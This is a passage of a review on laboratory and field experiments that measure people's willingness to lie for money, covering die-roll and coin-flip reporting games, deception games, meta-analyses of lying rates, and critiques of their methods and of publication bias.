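# The price people put on honesty: experiments on lying for money

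## The experiments and how a price is read from them

Experiments on lying for money are a small field shared by economists and psychologists. The researcher pays people according to what they report, makes sure that a false report carries no penalty, and measures how much false reporting occurs. Many people report truthfully even though they earn less by doing so, whereas standard economic theory predicts that everyone will claim whatever pays best. This reluctance to lie, even when lying pays and nobody can punish it, is usually called lying aversion.

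*Deception: The Role of Consequences* (Gneezy, 2005) sets out two older positions on lying. Augustine held that every lie is a sin, and Kant was as strict. The "homo economicus" of economic theory cares only about himself, and so lies whenever a lie pays. The field developed between these positions, where a person would refuse to lie for a small sum but agree for a larger one. Such a person has a lying cost, which is the psychological cost of telling a lie, expressed as the sum of money that would just offset it. The price of honesty is the smallest gain for which a given person would lie in a given situation, and it is finite if some sum is enough.

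In a reporting game, people privately roll a die or flip a coin and earn money according to what they report. The privacy matters because people who are watched have reasons to be truthful other than disliking lies. Experimenters can't see who lies, but they can estimate how many do because they know the odds. If a thousand people each flip a fair coin and report honestly, close to five hundred will report heads. If six hundred report heads, about a hundred of them lied.

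### The die-roll game

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, designed the version that most later studies copy. They ran it in Zurich between 2004 and 2007, at the end of other laboratory sessions, and it took under ten minutes. Students read on a screen that they would receive a small extra payment for filling in a questionnaire, and that a die roll would determine the amount. A roll of 1 to 5 earned that number of Swiss francs (a franc was worth about 80 US cents), and a 6 earned nothing. Each student rolled the die, memorised the first throw and typed it in.

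Much of the design was meant to make it obvious to students that their throws were private. The experimenters stayed out of the room. The instructions asked students to throw the die at least twice, supposedly to check that it worked, so the face left showing on the desk did not have to match the number entered on the screen. The extra throws also made lying easier, because a student could report a number that had come up on a throw that didn't count. The experimenters made the 6 worth nothing because a student who rolled the highest face and got no money might feel entitled to correct the injustice.

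The experimenter in this game never sees an individual lie, and the only loser is the research budget. Here is what the 389 first-time participants in the basic version reported:

| Payoff claimed (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Share if all were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

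The table gives two estimates. The first is the share of honest people. A 6 pays nothing, so the people who reported one were presumably honest. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so multiplying the 6.4% who reported a 6 by six gives an estimate of 39% honest. The second is the share of people who maximise their income. Reports of 5 exceed the one-sixth expected by chance by about 18 percentage points. Some people willing to lie for the top payoff would have actually rolled a 5, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi multiplied the excess by 6/5 to get 22%. This is an upper limit, because others may also have falsely reported a 5, such as people who lie only when the gain is large.

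Both figures are imprecise. The 39% is estimated from the 25 people who claimed zero, and the usual binomial formula gives it a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 53%.

The two estimates leave nearly two-fifths of the participants unaccounted for. The excess of fours suggests that some of them lied, but for less than the maximum payoff. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi call these people partial liars and estimate that they made up about 20% of the group. Their behavior is hard to explain simply, since someone already willing to lie could have earned another franc by reporting a 5. They may have wanted to disguise the lie. When the researchers paid 41 newcomers to guess how others had reported, 25 did not expect fours to be over-reported, so a 4 could still have looked honest to them.

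Several variants tested what the pattern depended on. In one, each student took an envelope containing five one-franc coins, removed their payoff, sealed the rest in a second envelope and dropped it into a box at the door, so the experimenter could trace neither the rolls nor the claims. The share reporting a five rose from 29% to 33% and the share reporting a four fell from 29% to 24%, changes well within chance. In another variant, whatever a student did not claim of the five francs went to a fellow participant, so lying took money from someone in the room. The share reporting a five stayed at 27%, while the share reporting a four fell from 40% to 26%. With about 80 people in each group, the difference was not significant, and Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi concede that they had little statistical power here. Tripling all the payoffs made no clear difference either.

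The most important variant for reading a price had no die. Thirty-four students were free to choose any payment from zero to five francs. Twenty-nine took five francs, four took four, and one took one. So about 15% left money behind when taking the maximum required no lie, apparently because they did not want to be greedy or look greedy. The group is small, but the result suggests that some of the money people leave in the die game may have nothing to do with lying.

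Because the game was added on to other experiments, 111 people happened to play it twice, which provided a further check. The share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second. Multiplying the share of zero claims by six gives an estimate of 70% honest the first time and 27% the second, but these figures rest on only 13 and 5 people who claimed zero. A test on the paired reports shows that the rise in high claims is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the price these people put on honesty was not a fixed trait.

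### Coins, and numbers that exist only in the mind

A coin toss is simpler still, because it has only a winning and a losing result, so nobody can lie partially. In *Luck or cheating?*, Bucciol and Piovesan (2011) had children aged 5 to 15 privately toss a coin with one white and one black side and write down the result. Only those who wrote "white" got a prize. The children reported white more than half the time, but far from always. Abeler, Becker and Falk (2012) telephoned a representative sample of Germans, who tossed a coin at home and reported the result over the phone. Here too, the experimenters paid for lies but could not identify any individual one.

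Because a die roll or coin flip is a physical event, a suspicious participant may still worry that a hidden camera or a loaded die could give a liar away. This fear of being found out or suspected as a liar, called the exposure concern, is distinct from the dislike of lying itself. It makes a lying cost harder to measure, because both motives push people towards the truth and both may grow with the money on offer.

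The mind game removes the physical evidence. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, gave participants at a San Diego laboratory a die and a sheet of paper and asked them to do the following:

1. Think of a number from 1 to 6 and remember it.
2. Roll the die in private and write down the number that came up.
3. Mark "Yes" if it was the number they had thought of, and "No" if it was not.

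In the mind game, "Yes" meant that the die had matched the number a participant had thought of, and it paid a fixed sum. "No" paid nothing. Even a camera above the die could not expose a false "Yes", because only the participant knew the number. Other participants played an ordinary die game in which reporting a 5 paid the same sum and any other number paid nothing. The chance of winning honestly is one in six in both games. If more people claim to win in the mind game, a plausible reason is that they don't fear being exposed. Kajackaite and Gneezy ran each game at $1, $5, $20 and $50, with 75 different people at each sum, and found that lying rose with the stakes in the mind game but not in the die game.

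The experimenter again bears the loss, except in a two-player version that Kajackaite and Gneezy added. In that version, answering "Yes" paid the participant and left their partner with nothing, and answering "No" did the reverse.

The mind game has its own weakness, because a thought is an unreliable record. Someone who rolls a 4 can half persuade herself that she had thought of 4. Kajackaite and Gneezy grant that such self-deception might explain part of the extra claiming, though not why the extra claiming should grow with the money. In *Cheating in mind games*, Jiang (2013) compared two versions of the game and found that changing only the order of the steps significantly affected how much people cheated, even though no one could enforce that order. The choice of game can also hide effects. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* compares an observed online game, with the random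 draw on the participant's own screen, with one in which participants choose a colour in their minds. It finds that the observed game is more likely to show no significant difference between treatments.

### The deception game

In the deception game, the lie is no longer private and it has a victim. Gneezy introduced the game in 2005, and *Deception: The Role of Guilt* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) sets out its structure. There are two players, a sender and a receiver, and two options, A and B. Only the sender knows what each option pays. The sender tells the receiver either that A will earn the receiver more money than B, or that B will earn the receiver more than A. The receiver then picks an option, which determines what both players earn.

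In the mildest treatment, A paid the sender $5 and the receiver $6, and B paid the sender $6 and the receiver $5. A sender who recommended B was lying to move one dollar from the receiver to himself. In a second treatment, A paid the receiver $15, so the lie still gained the sender one dollar but cost the receiver ten. In a third, the lie gained the sender ten dollars and cost the receiver ten. Comparing the treatments separates the effect of the sender's gain from that of the receiver's loss, and both affected how often senders lied.

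The experimenter knows the payoffs and the message, so can identify each lie, and the person who loses from a lie is another participant. These are advantages over die-roll experiments. One complication is that a lie misleads only if the receiver believes it. A sender who expects the receiver to do the opposite of what the message says might tell the truth in order to mislead. In Gneezy's experiment, receivers followed the message about 80% of the time, and senders expected roughly that, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

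A sender may also choose the true message out of kindness, even if they don't mind lying. To separate the two motives, Gneezy ran a control in which the first player chose between A and B without sending a message, and the choice took effect with a probability of 80%. If people didn't mind lying, they should pick the selfish option as often in the control as they lied to get it in the game. They picked it more often in the control, which suggests some aversion to lying itself.

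Kajackaite and Gneezy also point out that the rules of the deception game present the false message as one of two permitted moves. In a die-roll game, participants report the number they rolled, and their instructions don't mention making one up. People might well feel freer to lie in the deception game, so a price from one game may not apply to the other.

### From reports to a share of liars

In a game with only two outcomes, a single formula turns reports into lies. Let $p$ be the true probability of the winning outcome and $q$ the share of people who report it. A fraction $p$ of the group wins honestly. Of the remaining $1-p$, some fraction $L$ lies and claims a win. The reported share is therefore $q = p + (1-p)L$, and solving for $L$ gives

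$$L = \frac{q - p}{1 - p}$$

$L$ is the share of liars among participants who could gain by lying, not among the whole group. In the ordinary die game at $1, for example, 25% of Kajackaite and Gneezy's participants claimed the winning 5, while the chance of rolling it was 16.7%. The formula gives a liar share of 10%.

The formula assumes that nobody lies downwards, meaning that no one who won reports a loss. A winner who is anxious to look honest might do exactly that. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, tested the assumption with a computerised draw that let them recover the true result, and found no one who lied downwards. This supports the assumption but does not fully establish it for private games, where a modest claim could make someone look honest in a way that it cannot when the draw is on record. If some winners do report a loss, the formula understates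 how many losers lied.

Chance also affects the estimate. An honest group of 75 die-rollers will not report exactly 16.7% wins, and its estimated share of liars can easily fall anywhere between minus 10% and plus 10%. The 10% above is therefore at the edge of what luck alone could produce.

Games with more than two outcomes need a different yardstick, because a person can lie by a little or a lot. The yardstick of Abeler and colleagues is the standardized report. It is 0 when a group earns what honest people would earn on average, and 1 when everyone claims the maximum. For a group that earns at least the honest average,

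$$\text{standardized report} = \frac{\text{average payoff} - \text{honest average}}{\text{maximum payoff} - \text{honest average}}$$

For reports below the honest average, the denominator is the distance from the honest average to the lowest payoff, so the lowest possible score is −1. In the Zurich die game, the honest average is 2.50 francs and the maximum is 5. The shares in the table above give an average claim of about 3.52 francs, which is a standardized report of 0.41. The group took about two-fifths of the extra money available from lying.

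A coin flip shows how the two measures are related. Suppose heads pays $1, tails pays nothing, and 62% of people report heads. Honest people would average 50 cents each, and people who lied whenever they flipped tails would average $1. This group averages 62 cents, so its standardized report is (62 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.24. The liar share is (0.62 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), which is also 24%. The two measures always match in a two-outcome game because the amount of money cancels out, leaving the same formula. About 24% of those who flipped tails lied, and the group passed up about three-quarters of what it could have gained by lying.

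These numbers are close to real results. Abeler and colleagues estimate from their pooled data that participants in a typical experiment with a top payment of $1 take home 62 cents and forgo 38. Those 38 cents are 38% of the whole dollar, but 76%, or about three-quarters, of the 50 cents that lying could have added.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that nobody lies downward. If one in twenty of those who flipped heads had reported tails, the same 62% would imply that 29% of the tails-flippers lied rather than 24%, though the amount of money people gave up would be the same. This is why Abeler and colleagues caution that, without further assumptions, reporting games cannot show how many people lied or by how much. They show only how much money people gave up.

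### From a share of liars to a price

To get from such figures to a price one needs some model of how a person decides. The simplest one, which Kajackaite and Gneezy write down, is a threshold rule. Take the payoff from the lie, subtract the payoff from the truth, and call the difference the gain. Each person has a lying cost $C$, and lies when

$$\text{gain} > C$$

The rule allows for three types of people. Someone with a cost of zero lies for any gain at all, as homo economicus would. Someone with an infinite cost never lies, as Augustine and Kant demanded. Someone with a finite positive cost tells the truth when the stakes (the amount a person gains by lying) are below the threshold and lies when they are above it. Only this type changes behaviour when the stakes go up.

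Kajackaite and Gneezy assume for simplicity that each person's $C$ is the same whatever the size of the lie. That fits a coin flip well enough. It fits the Zurich die less well, since a person with a fixed cost should go straight to 5 if she lies at all, and many stopped at 4. Kajackaite and Gneezy also add a second cost for the fear of exposure, so a person lies only if the gain exceeds both costs combined. This makes the price of honesty in a given game higher than the lying cost alone. If the fear grows faster than the money, as they suppose it does in the ordinary die game, a person might lie for $20 but tell the truth for $50, and no single threshold would describe her.

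If fear is set aside, the coin experiment, in which sixty-two of a hundred people reported heads, gives only limited information about individual prices. The thirty-eight who reported tails passed up a dollar, so each has a price of at least a dollar. It could be $1.10 or $10,000, or there may be no sum for which they would lie. Of the sixty-two who reported heads, about fifty really flipped heads, so their reports don't show whether they would have lied. The other twelve or so lied and have prices below a dollar, but nobody knows who they are. The chance that any one person who reported heads lied is 12 in 62, or about 19%.

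The average also doesn't show how prices are spread. A liar share of 24% at $1 could come from a population where 24% of people have no lying cost and the rest would never lie for any money. It could also come from a population where everybody has a price, which is below a dollar for 24% of them and between one and five dollars for the others. At $10, the liar share would still be 24% in the first population but would be 100% in the second. Dividing the forgone money by the number of people therefore doesn't measure what honesty is worth to the average person, because someone with an infinite price and someone with a price of $1.10 forgo the same dollar.

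If the threshold rule holds, the share of people who lie at a given sum is the share whose price is below it. Running the game at several sums with comparable groups therefore shows how prices are distributed, at least up to the largest sum offered, but not what any particular person's price is.

To work out the price a person puts on honesty, the researcher has to see the lies. *Measuring lying aversion* (Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia, 2013) reports a game, run in Munich, that was designed to show them. The sender learns a number from 1 to 6 and sends the receiver a true or false message about what it is. The sender earns 10 units plus twice the number in the message, whatever the receiver does, so senders don't have to guess whether the receiver will trust them to know what a lie would earn. A receiver who follows a true message earns 10, one who follows a false message earns nothing,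 and one who ignores the message earns 3. In each of 24 rounds, the 36 senders stated what they would say for each of the six possible numbers.

A sender's answers show the range her price falls in. If she claims a 6 when the number is 3 but tells the truth when it is 4, she has lied to gain 6 units but not to gain 4, so under the threshold rule her price is between 4 and 6. Some senders did lie about low numbers and tell the truth about high ones. Five of the 36 told the truth every time, and another five claimed a 6 whenever the number was lower. Gneezy and colleagues note that the largest gain on offer was 10 units, so a sender who never lied may just have had a price above that.

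The researchers also acknowledge a drawback to seeing the lies. The senders knew that the experimenter could see everything they sent, so they may have kept closer to the rules than they would when rolling a die in private. The measured price is for a particular person lying to a particular victim in front of an observer, and it might well be lower or higher if any of these changed.

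## How much money people give up to stay honest

A result from one laboratory in Zurich or San Diego may not hold elsewhere, so two groups of researchers have pooled the field's experiments in meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. Abeler and colleagues pooled only reporting games. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies* (2019), also included deception games and a puzzle task in which people mark their own work. Both groups found that people leave a good deal of money unclaimed. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the averages and whether people behave the same way outside an experiment.

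### Ninety studies of dice and coins

Abeler and colleagues included ordinary reporting games and mind games, as long as the experimenter knew the odds but not the result. They left out experiments with hypothetical payments and experiments in which one person's pay depended on what other participants did. They also left out experiments that people could choose to join after hearing the rules, since these would tend to attract cheats.

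Abeler and colleagues combined 90 studies with 429 treatments, in which 44,390 people in 47 countries made 270,616 reports. About half of these people were students, and the rest included representative national samples, children, bankers and nuns. Abeler and colleagues got raw data from the original researchers for 54 of the studies and reconstructed the individual reports for the others from published graphs and tables.

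The average standardized report was 0.234, so people took a little under a quarter of the extra money they could have made by lying. The Zurich die game, at 0.41, was above average.

The precision of the 0.234 average depends on whether participants count as independent observations. If they do, the data rule out an average of 0.25 or more. But people in the same study share a laboratory, a set of instructions and usually a culture, so they are not really independent. Allowing for this, Abeler and colleagues can rule out only averages of 0.38 or more. The usual summary is that people give up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying, but the more cautious calculation supports only the claim that they give up at least three-fifths.

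Reports follow four patterns. First, the average report falls well short of the maximum. Second, people never all give the same report. Whatever the odds in the game, even the most common report made up clearly less than 79% of the total. Third, when all outcomes are equally likely, people report the better-paid ones more often. Fourth, in games with more than three outcomes, people also over-report some outcomes below the top one. In games with six outcomes, the second-best result made up more than one-sixth of reports in almost every treatment.

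This last finding means that the surplus of fours was not specific to Zurich. If everyone either was fully honest or always claimed the maximum, people would over-report only the top outcome. Any explanation of lying aversion therefore has to allow for partial liars.

Games with repeated reports reveal more about individuals. A single claim of a winning coin flip doesn't show whether a person lied, but someone who claims twenty wins in a row has either lied or had one-in-a-million luck. On the website that accompanies their paper, Abeler and colleagues report that fewer than one in twenty participants in repeated coin-flip games claimed the winning side every time. This suggests that the "homo economicus" of economic theory is rare, at least in pure form, though the true share could be higher because some people who don't mind lying may have reported a few losses to avoid suspicion. Reports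 also didn't rise over the course of a session. By contrast, the Zurich participants who played twice claimed more the second time, although they played in separate sessions.

Abeler and colleagues also compare honesty with other well-known cases of people giving up money. In a typical reporting game with a top payment of $1, people forgo 38 cents. In a dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger, people give away 28 cents per dollar on average. In a trust game, where one player sends money to another who decides how much to return, the second player forgoes 38 cents per dollar. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The responding players forgo less than 16 cents per dollar on average.

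The comparison gives only the rough size of the effect because the games have different starting points. A perfectly honest coin-flipper forgoes 50 cents on average through bad luck alone, while a dictator can give away anything from nothing to the whole dollar. The games also differ in who benefits, since a dictator's gift goes to another person, while in most reporting games the unclaimed money stays in a research budget.

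### How the amount of lying varies by task

Gerlach and colleagues examined whether different experimental tasks lead to the same conclusions. In January 2018 they searched for all work citing the papers that introduced four popular tasks, and asked for unpublished work through academic mailing lists. They kept only experiments in which people reported once, anonymously, for a real reward and with no risk of punishment. That left 130 articles with 44,050 choices. The abstract lists 565 experiments, but the analysis covers 558, counting each experimental condition as a separate experiment.

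Three of the tasks are the deception game, the coin flip and the die roll. Gerlach and colleagues sort the reporting games by the number of possible outcomes. They call any game with two outcomes a "coin flip", even if it is played with a die, and any game with more than two a "die roll".

In the remaining task, the matrix task, participants get a set of grids, each containing twelve numbers such as 4.56, and look for the pair in each grid that adds up to exactly 10. When time runs out, they count the grids they solved and pay themselves accordingly. Some experimenters estimate cheating by comparing the claimed scores with those of a control group whose answers they check. Others put a hidden code on the sheets to match each person's claim to their real score.

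| Task | Experiments | Choices | Average standardized report | Share of liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception game | 165 | 9,243 | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | 163 | 13,879 | 31% | about 30% |
| Die roll | 129 | 14,835 | 30% | 52% |
| Matrix task | 101 | 6,093 | 17% | 48% |

The share of liars in the table comes from a smaller set of experiments than the standardized report, because Gerlach and colleagues needed individual data to calculate it for the die-roll and matrix tasks. For die rolls, they followed Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi in counting the people who reported the worst outcome and assuming they were honest. The 52% is an upper limit, because someone who rolls the worst number has the most to gain by lying and so is more likely to lie than someone who rolls a middling one.

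Coin flips and die rolls produce nearly the same standardized report, but the die-roll games seem to contain many more liars. Both results could hold if liars in die-roll games lie by less. If the estimated 52% who lied in those games had all claimed the maximum, the standardized report would have been 52%. It was 30%, so the average liar took a bit under three-fifths of what was available. The same calculation for the matrix task gives about a third. These figures are rough because each combines numbers from different sets of experiments, but they suggest that people who can lie a little often do.

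Gerlach and colleagues offer two possible reasons why people stretch the truth less in the matrix task, and the data give some support to both. First, a perfect score is hard to believe. In 91% of the matrix experiments nobody really solved every grid, whereas anyone can roll the best number on a die. Second, three-quarters of the matrix experiments secretly recorded individual performance while leading people to think that they didn't, compared with 4% of the die-roll experiments. Participants who suspected this had good reason to be careful. The matrix figures also include honest mistakes, because some people miscount or believe they have found a pair when they haven't.

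The deception game has the highest standardized report. This may be partly because the game presents a false message as one of two permitted moves. Gerlach and colleagues also warn against comparing this figure directly with those from the other tasks, because it can never fall below zero. In the other tasks, groups with unlucky rolls can score below zero, which offsets the groups with lucky rolls.

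Gerlach and colleagues' averages for coin flips and die rolls are somewhat higher than the 0.234 that Abeler and colleagues found. For a coin flip, the difference corresponds to 66% of people claiming to have won, rather than 62%. One likely reason is that Gerlach and colleagues excluded games with repeated reports, in which people claim less. They also gave small experiments nearly as much weight as large ones.

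### Age, sex and setting

Men lied slightly more than women. Gerlach and colleagues estimate that 42% of men and 38% of women lied, and the standardized reports also differed by four percentage points. Abeler and colleagues found a gap of six points on the same scale. Earlier experiments disagreed on whether men and women differed, which isn't surprising when the effect is this small and most experiments have few participants.

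Younger people lied more than older people. The standardized report fell by 0.28 percentage points for each year of age, or about 11 points between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old. The pattern appeared in every task except the matrix task. Gerlach and colleagues caution that they did not follow the same people over time, so the cause could be differences between generations rather than aging.

The experiment's setting mattered more. The average standardized report was 36% in laboratories, 33% online or by telephone, and 26% in field experiments, where people play the games in ordinary surroundings. Differences in the tasks complicate this comparison, since researchers used coin flips more often in the field and deception games more often in laboratories. After adjusting for the task and several other differences, Gerlach and colleagues still found standardized reports 13 percentage points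 lower in the field than in the laboratory.

Results also vary with how researchers run their experiments. The share of liars was about 11 percentage points higher among participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, than in student samples. Many of these workers take surveys every day and may be quicker to notice that they can misreport. When experimenters deceived participants about the study, standardized reports were 8 points lower. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that participants sensed the deception and behaved as though someone was watching.

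Most of this evidence comes from young people in rich countries. The median age was 24, the participants were students in about 77% of the experiments, and most of the data came from the United States and Germany. Results also varied widely within each task. Standardized reports ranged from −33% to 100%, and in the die-roll games, recorded differences in setting, participants and incentives explained essentially none of this variation.

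### Can anyone average such different experiments?

The scatter is central to *Meaningless Means #3*, a critique by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2023) on Data Colada, their blog about the reliability of behavioural research. They look closely at some of the most extreme experiments behind one result from Gerlach and colleagues, that 52% of people lie in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks.

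In one experiment, German students chose between two games. One paid two euros if they rolled a certain number in front of the experimenter. The other paid one euro if they rolled in private and reported that number. The private game makes sense only for a person who plans to cheat, and everyone who chose it seemed to do so. The experiment was therefore counted as "everybody lied", but the share of students who chose the private game, 47%, would be a better measure of dishonesty.

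Two other "everybody lied" results came from students who flipped a coin four times in private and earned a euro for each tails. The chance of getting no tails is one in sixteen, so about four of the 60 students who did this in a laboratory should have reported zero, but none did. Because the method counts only the people who report the worst outcome, those roughly four missing reports were enough to class all 60 students as liars.

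Gerlach and colleagues made this worse by recording negative liar shares as zero. If everyone in such a group is honest, five people might still report no tails by luck, which would imply a liar share of −25%, or three might, which would imply +25%. Over many experiments these errors should cancel out, but they can't if the negative shares are counted as zero. When Simmons and colleagues simulated completely honest groups of 60 people, this rule made them look 21.7% dishonest on average.

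The post describes a study in which students privately flipped a coin for a Lindt chocolate. It ran in 16 countries under three conditions and was counted as 48 experiments. These included 11 of the 14 coin-flip experiments in which nobody seemed to lie. The students in those 11 may have been honest, or may just not have wanted a chocolate enough to lie for one. Counting the study once instead of 48 times would raise the average share of liars in coin-flip tasks from 30% to 35%.

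Simmons and colleagues don't think better coding would solve the problem. Researchers chose the participants, prizes and instructions for their own reasons, and there is no natural population of coin-flip experiments for an average to describe. One of the pooled die-roll groups consisted of 12 Franciscan nuns, who showed no sign of lying for gain. If someone ran many more die-roll experiments on Franciscan nuns, dice would start to look as if they reduced lying. To find out whether dice or coins lead to more lying, researchers need to randomly assign similar people to one or the other and keep everything else the same.

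Gerlach and colleagues accepted several of these points in their reply, which the post reproduces. They had miscoded two conditions of one study, and they agreed that they should have left out the experiment in which students chose their game. They corrected the data, allowed negative shares, and kept only studies in which at least 20 people would be expected to see the worst outcome. They then estimated that 50% of participants lied in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks, a gap of 20 points instead of 22. They also agreed that only controlled experiments can show what causes the gap.

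The coding mistakes turned out to matter little, but the deeper objection stands. It applies to Abeler and colleagues' figure of 0.234 as well, since it too depends on which experiments researchers happened to run. The chocolate study supplied 48 of their 429 treatments, though only about 3% of their participants. Both averages are best read as summaries of past experiments, not as a natural rate of lying that the next experiment should be expected to match.

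### Missing studies and disputed data

Journals prefer significant results, so experiments that find nothing often stay unpublished. Small experiments are noisy, and the ones that get published tend to be those with unusually large effects. Gerlach and colleagues checked for this publication bias by testing whether less precise experiments gave more extreme results. They found this pattern in the matrix task for the standardized report, though only marginally, and in coin flips for the share of liars, but in no other case.

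Gerlach and colleagues also tried statistical corrections that estimate what the missing experiments would have added. One correction raised the average for deception games. The corrections lowered the averages for die rolls and especially for the matrix task, and hardly changed the standardized report for coin flips. Gerlach and colleagues conclude that they found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost all their measures. They may well be right, but their tests gave conflicting results about which measures are biased and in which direction.

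*The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024), a reanalysis in *Meta-Psychology*, explains that journals select papers for significant hypothesis tests, and that converting results to a standardized report hides those tests, which makes the selection hard to detect. Bartoš went back to the 130 articles and found 286 usable tests in 99 of them. About two-thirds were significant at the usual 5% level.

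His main method, the z-curve, measures how far the significant results exceed the threshold for significance. Well-designed experiments on real effects should often exceed it by a wide margin. Bartoš found many results just above the threshold and few just below it, which probably means that many weaker results went unreported. He estimates that if researchers repeated the significant studies exactly, about 38% would produce a significant result again (95% interval: 26% to 49%). He also estimates that only about 8% of all the tests researchers ran, including unpublished ones, would have been significant.

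As many as 59% of the significant findings could be false positives, although the interval for that figure is 22% to 100%. A separate test flagged 11 of the 61 articles with more than one result as too good to be true, because their results varied less than expected from chance.

Bartoš did all the coding himself and might have noticed significant results more readily than nonsignificant ones. To check whether this affected his conclusions, he replaced some of the coded tests at random with simulated results from strong, fully reported studies. Replacing a quarter of the tests made no meaningful difference. His sample stops before 2019, so it can't be used to tell whether later reforms have helped.

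These results matter most for claims that some treatment makes people more or less honest. One well-known claim is that people cheat less on the matrix task after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, which Verschuere and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce in a large replication. The results matter less for estimates of how much people lie on average, because an author who wants to publish a paper on how reminders affect honesty needs a difference between two groups and has much less reason to care how much both groups lied.

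Bartoš also mentions a series of fraud allegations and retractions in the field, including retractions in *PNAS* in 2021 and *Psychological Science* in 2023. Several of the disputed papers have Francesca Gino or Dan Ariely among their authors, and both deny falsifying data. Two of the 90 studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled list Gino or Ariely by name. Ariely also co-authored a third, a five-country study led by Heather Mann, as its researchers note in Behavioral Scientist's *Does Culture Shape Our Underlying Tendencies Toward Dishonesty?*. Having an author whose other papers are disputed doesn't make a study's data false. The three studies supplied 2,671 participants, about 6% of the total, so leaving them out would still leave more than 41,000 people.

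There is more reason to worry about results from the matrix task. Ariely helped introduce it, and he and Gino used it in several later papers. Correcting for publication bias also lowered the average most for this task.

### Which figures survive

The firmest result is that people in reporting games claim much less than they could. This is true whether the best average is 0.23 or 0.30. Overturning it would take a large number of unpublished experiments in which nearly everybody claimed the maximum, and it is hard to see why researchers would have withheld them. Partial lying is also well supported, since it appears in almost every six-outcome game that Abeler and colleagues examined.

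After correction, the estimated share of people who lied is about 50% for die rolls and 30% for coin flips. These estimates describe past experiments fairly, but they don't show that dice make people less honest than coins do, and the die-roll figure is still an upper limit. The 17% average for the matrix task is the least reliable of the standardized reports.

The small difference between men and women is probably more reliable than most effects in this literature, because most of the experiments recorded participants' sex without setting out to study it, and Gerlach and colleagues included data from articles that never mentioned the comparison. It may still hold only for students. Claims about reminders, wording and other treatments need checking one by one, preferably against a large replication.

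### From the laboratory to ordinary life

*Representative evidence on lying costs* (Abeler, Becker and Falk, 2014) reports a telephone study of a representative German sample. Participants tossed a coin at home and reported results close to those expected from honest people. When the same researchers ran a similar game with students in a laboratory, they found lying.

Being at home can't fully explain the difference. Among the students who flipped a coin four times, one group of 66 reported from home through a website, and they too claimed more tails than chance would explain. Age probably contributes, but not enough, since at 0.28 points a year a 50-year-old would score only about 7 points below a 24-year-old. Speaking to a person may matter, and so may being asked a favour by a caller without having signed up for a paid experiment. Students in a laboratory have come to earn money, and may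 treat reporting a die roll as part of the job.

The meta-analysis by Gerlach and colleagues also found less lying outside the laboratory. In coin-flip games, standardized reports were 24 points lower online or by telephone than in laboratories, and 25 points lower in the field. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a separate meta-analysis of 87,771 decisions in tasks where people can cheat together, also found more lying in laboratories than in the field. If anything, laboratory experiments seem to overstate how much people lie for small sums. This may not hold for tax returns or insurance claims, because the sums are larger and people have had time to work out excuses.

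Another way to test the games is to check whether people who claim more in them also misbehave elsewhere. Abeler and colleagues cite six studies that found such a link. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (*Cheating in the lab predicts fraud in the field*, 2018) ran a die game with passengers on French public transport and found that cheating in the game was associated with travelling without a ticket. Hanna and Wang (*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, 2017) found that government nurses in India who claimed higher die rolls were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Cohn and Maréchal (*Laboratory measure of cheating predicts school misconduct*) found a similar link with misconduct among Swiss school pupils, including missing classes.

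These links are impressive because a single report is weak evidence about the person who made it. Most people who claim heads really flipped heads, and this noise makes any real link with misconduct look weaker than it is, unless the researchers use many flips or rolls per person. But studies that found no link would have been harder to publish, and nobody knows how many there are.

A link of this kind suggests that the games rank people in roughly the right order, with the fare-dodgers towards the dishonest end. It doesn't show that a person who passes up a dollar in a die game would do the same on the bus. The price of honesty could be several times higher in one setting than in the other, and the ranking would be the same.

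### Differences between countries

Reports vary less from one country to the next than one would expect if lying aversion were mainly a product of local law or custom. According to the website of Abeler and colleagues, even the countries with the most lying had an average standardized report of only about 0.5, so people there still passed up about half of what lying could have earned them. Adding the country to the paper's main statistical model raises the share of variation it explains from 37% to about 46%, but people in the same country still behave very differently across experiments.

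Studies designed to compare countries don't all agree. The study led by Mann tested 2,495 people in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States, using a version of the mind game with a virtual die on a tablet. The researchers tested students and members of the public, whom they found in coffee shops. Levels of dishonesty were similar in all five countries, according to the psychology news site PsyPost.

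Gerlach and colleagues point out that a country's level of corruption predicted die-roll reports across 23 countries but did not predict coin-flip reports across 16. The coin-flip comparison offered only a chocolate and had about 90 people per country, so it could easily have missed real differences. Where the link does appear, corrupt institutions may teach people to cheat, or people who cheat readily may produce corrupt institutions.

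*Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026) reports a variant of the Zurich game, played with and without a cheating partner, and with and without the chance to benefit a charity at no cost to the player. Without the charity option, the researchers detected no cheating, whether or not the partner cheated. With it, cheating rose significantly. A group can evidently appear completely honest in nearly the same game in which Zurich students claimed two-fifths of the extra money, although some cheating may have gone undetected.

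People also tend to overestimate how much others lie. PsyPost describes experiments in which participants could lie for money and then estimated how many others had lied. Across 31 comparisons, they overestimated the share of dishonest people by 13.6 percentage points on average, and only about a quarter of them guessed too low.

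## The view that lying has a personal cost that money can outweigh

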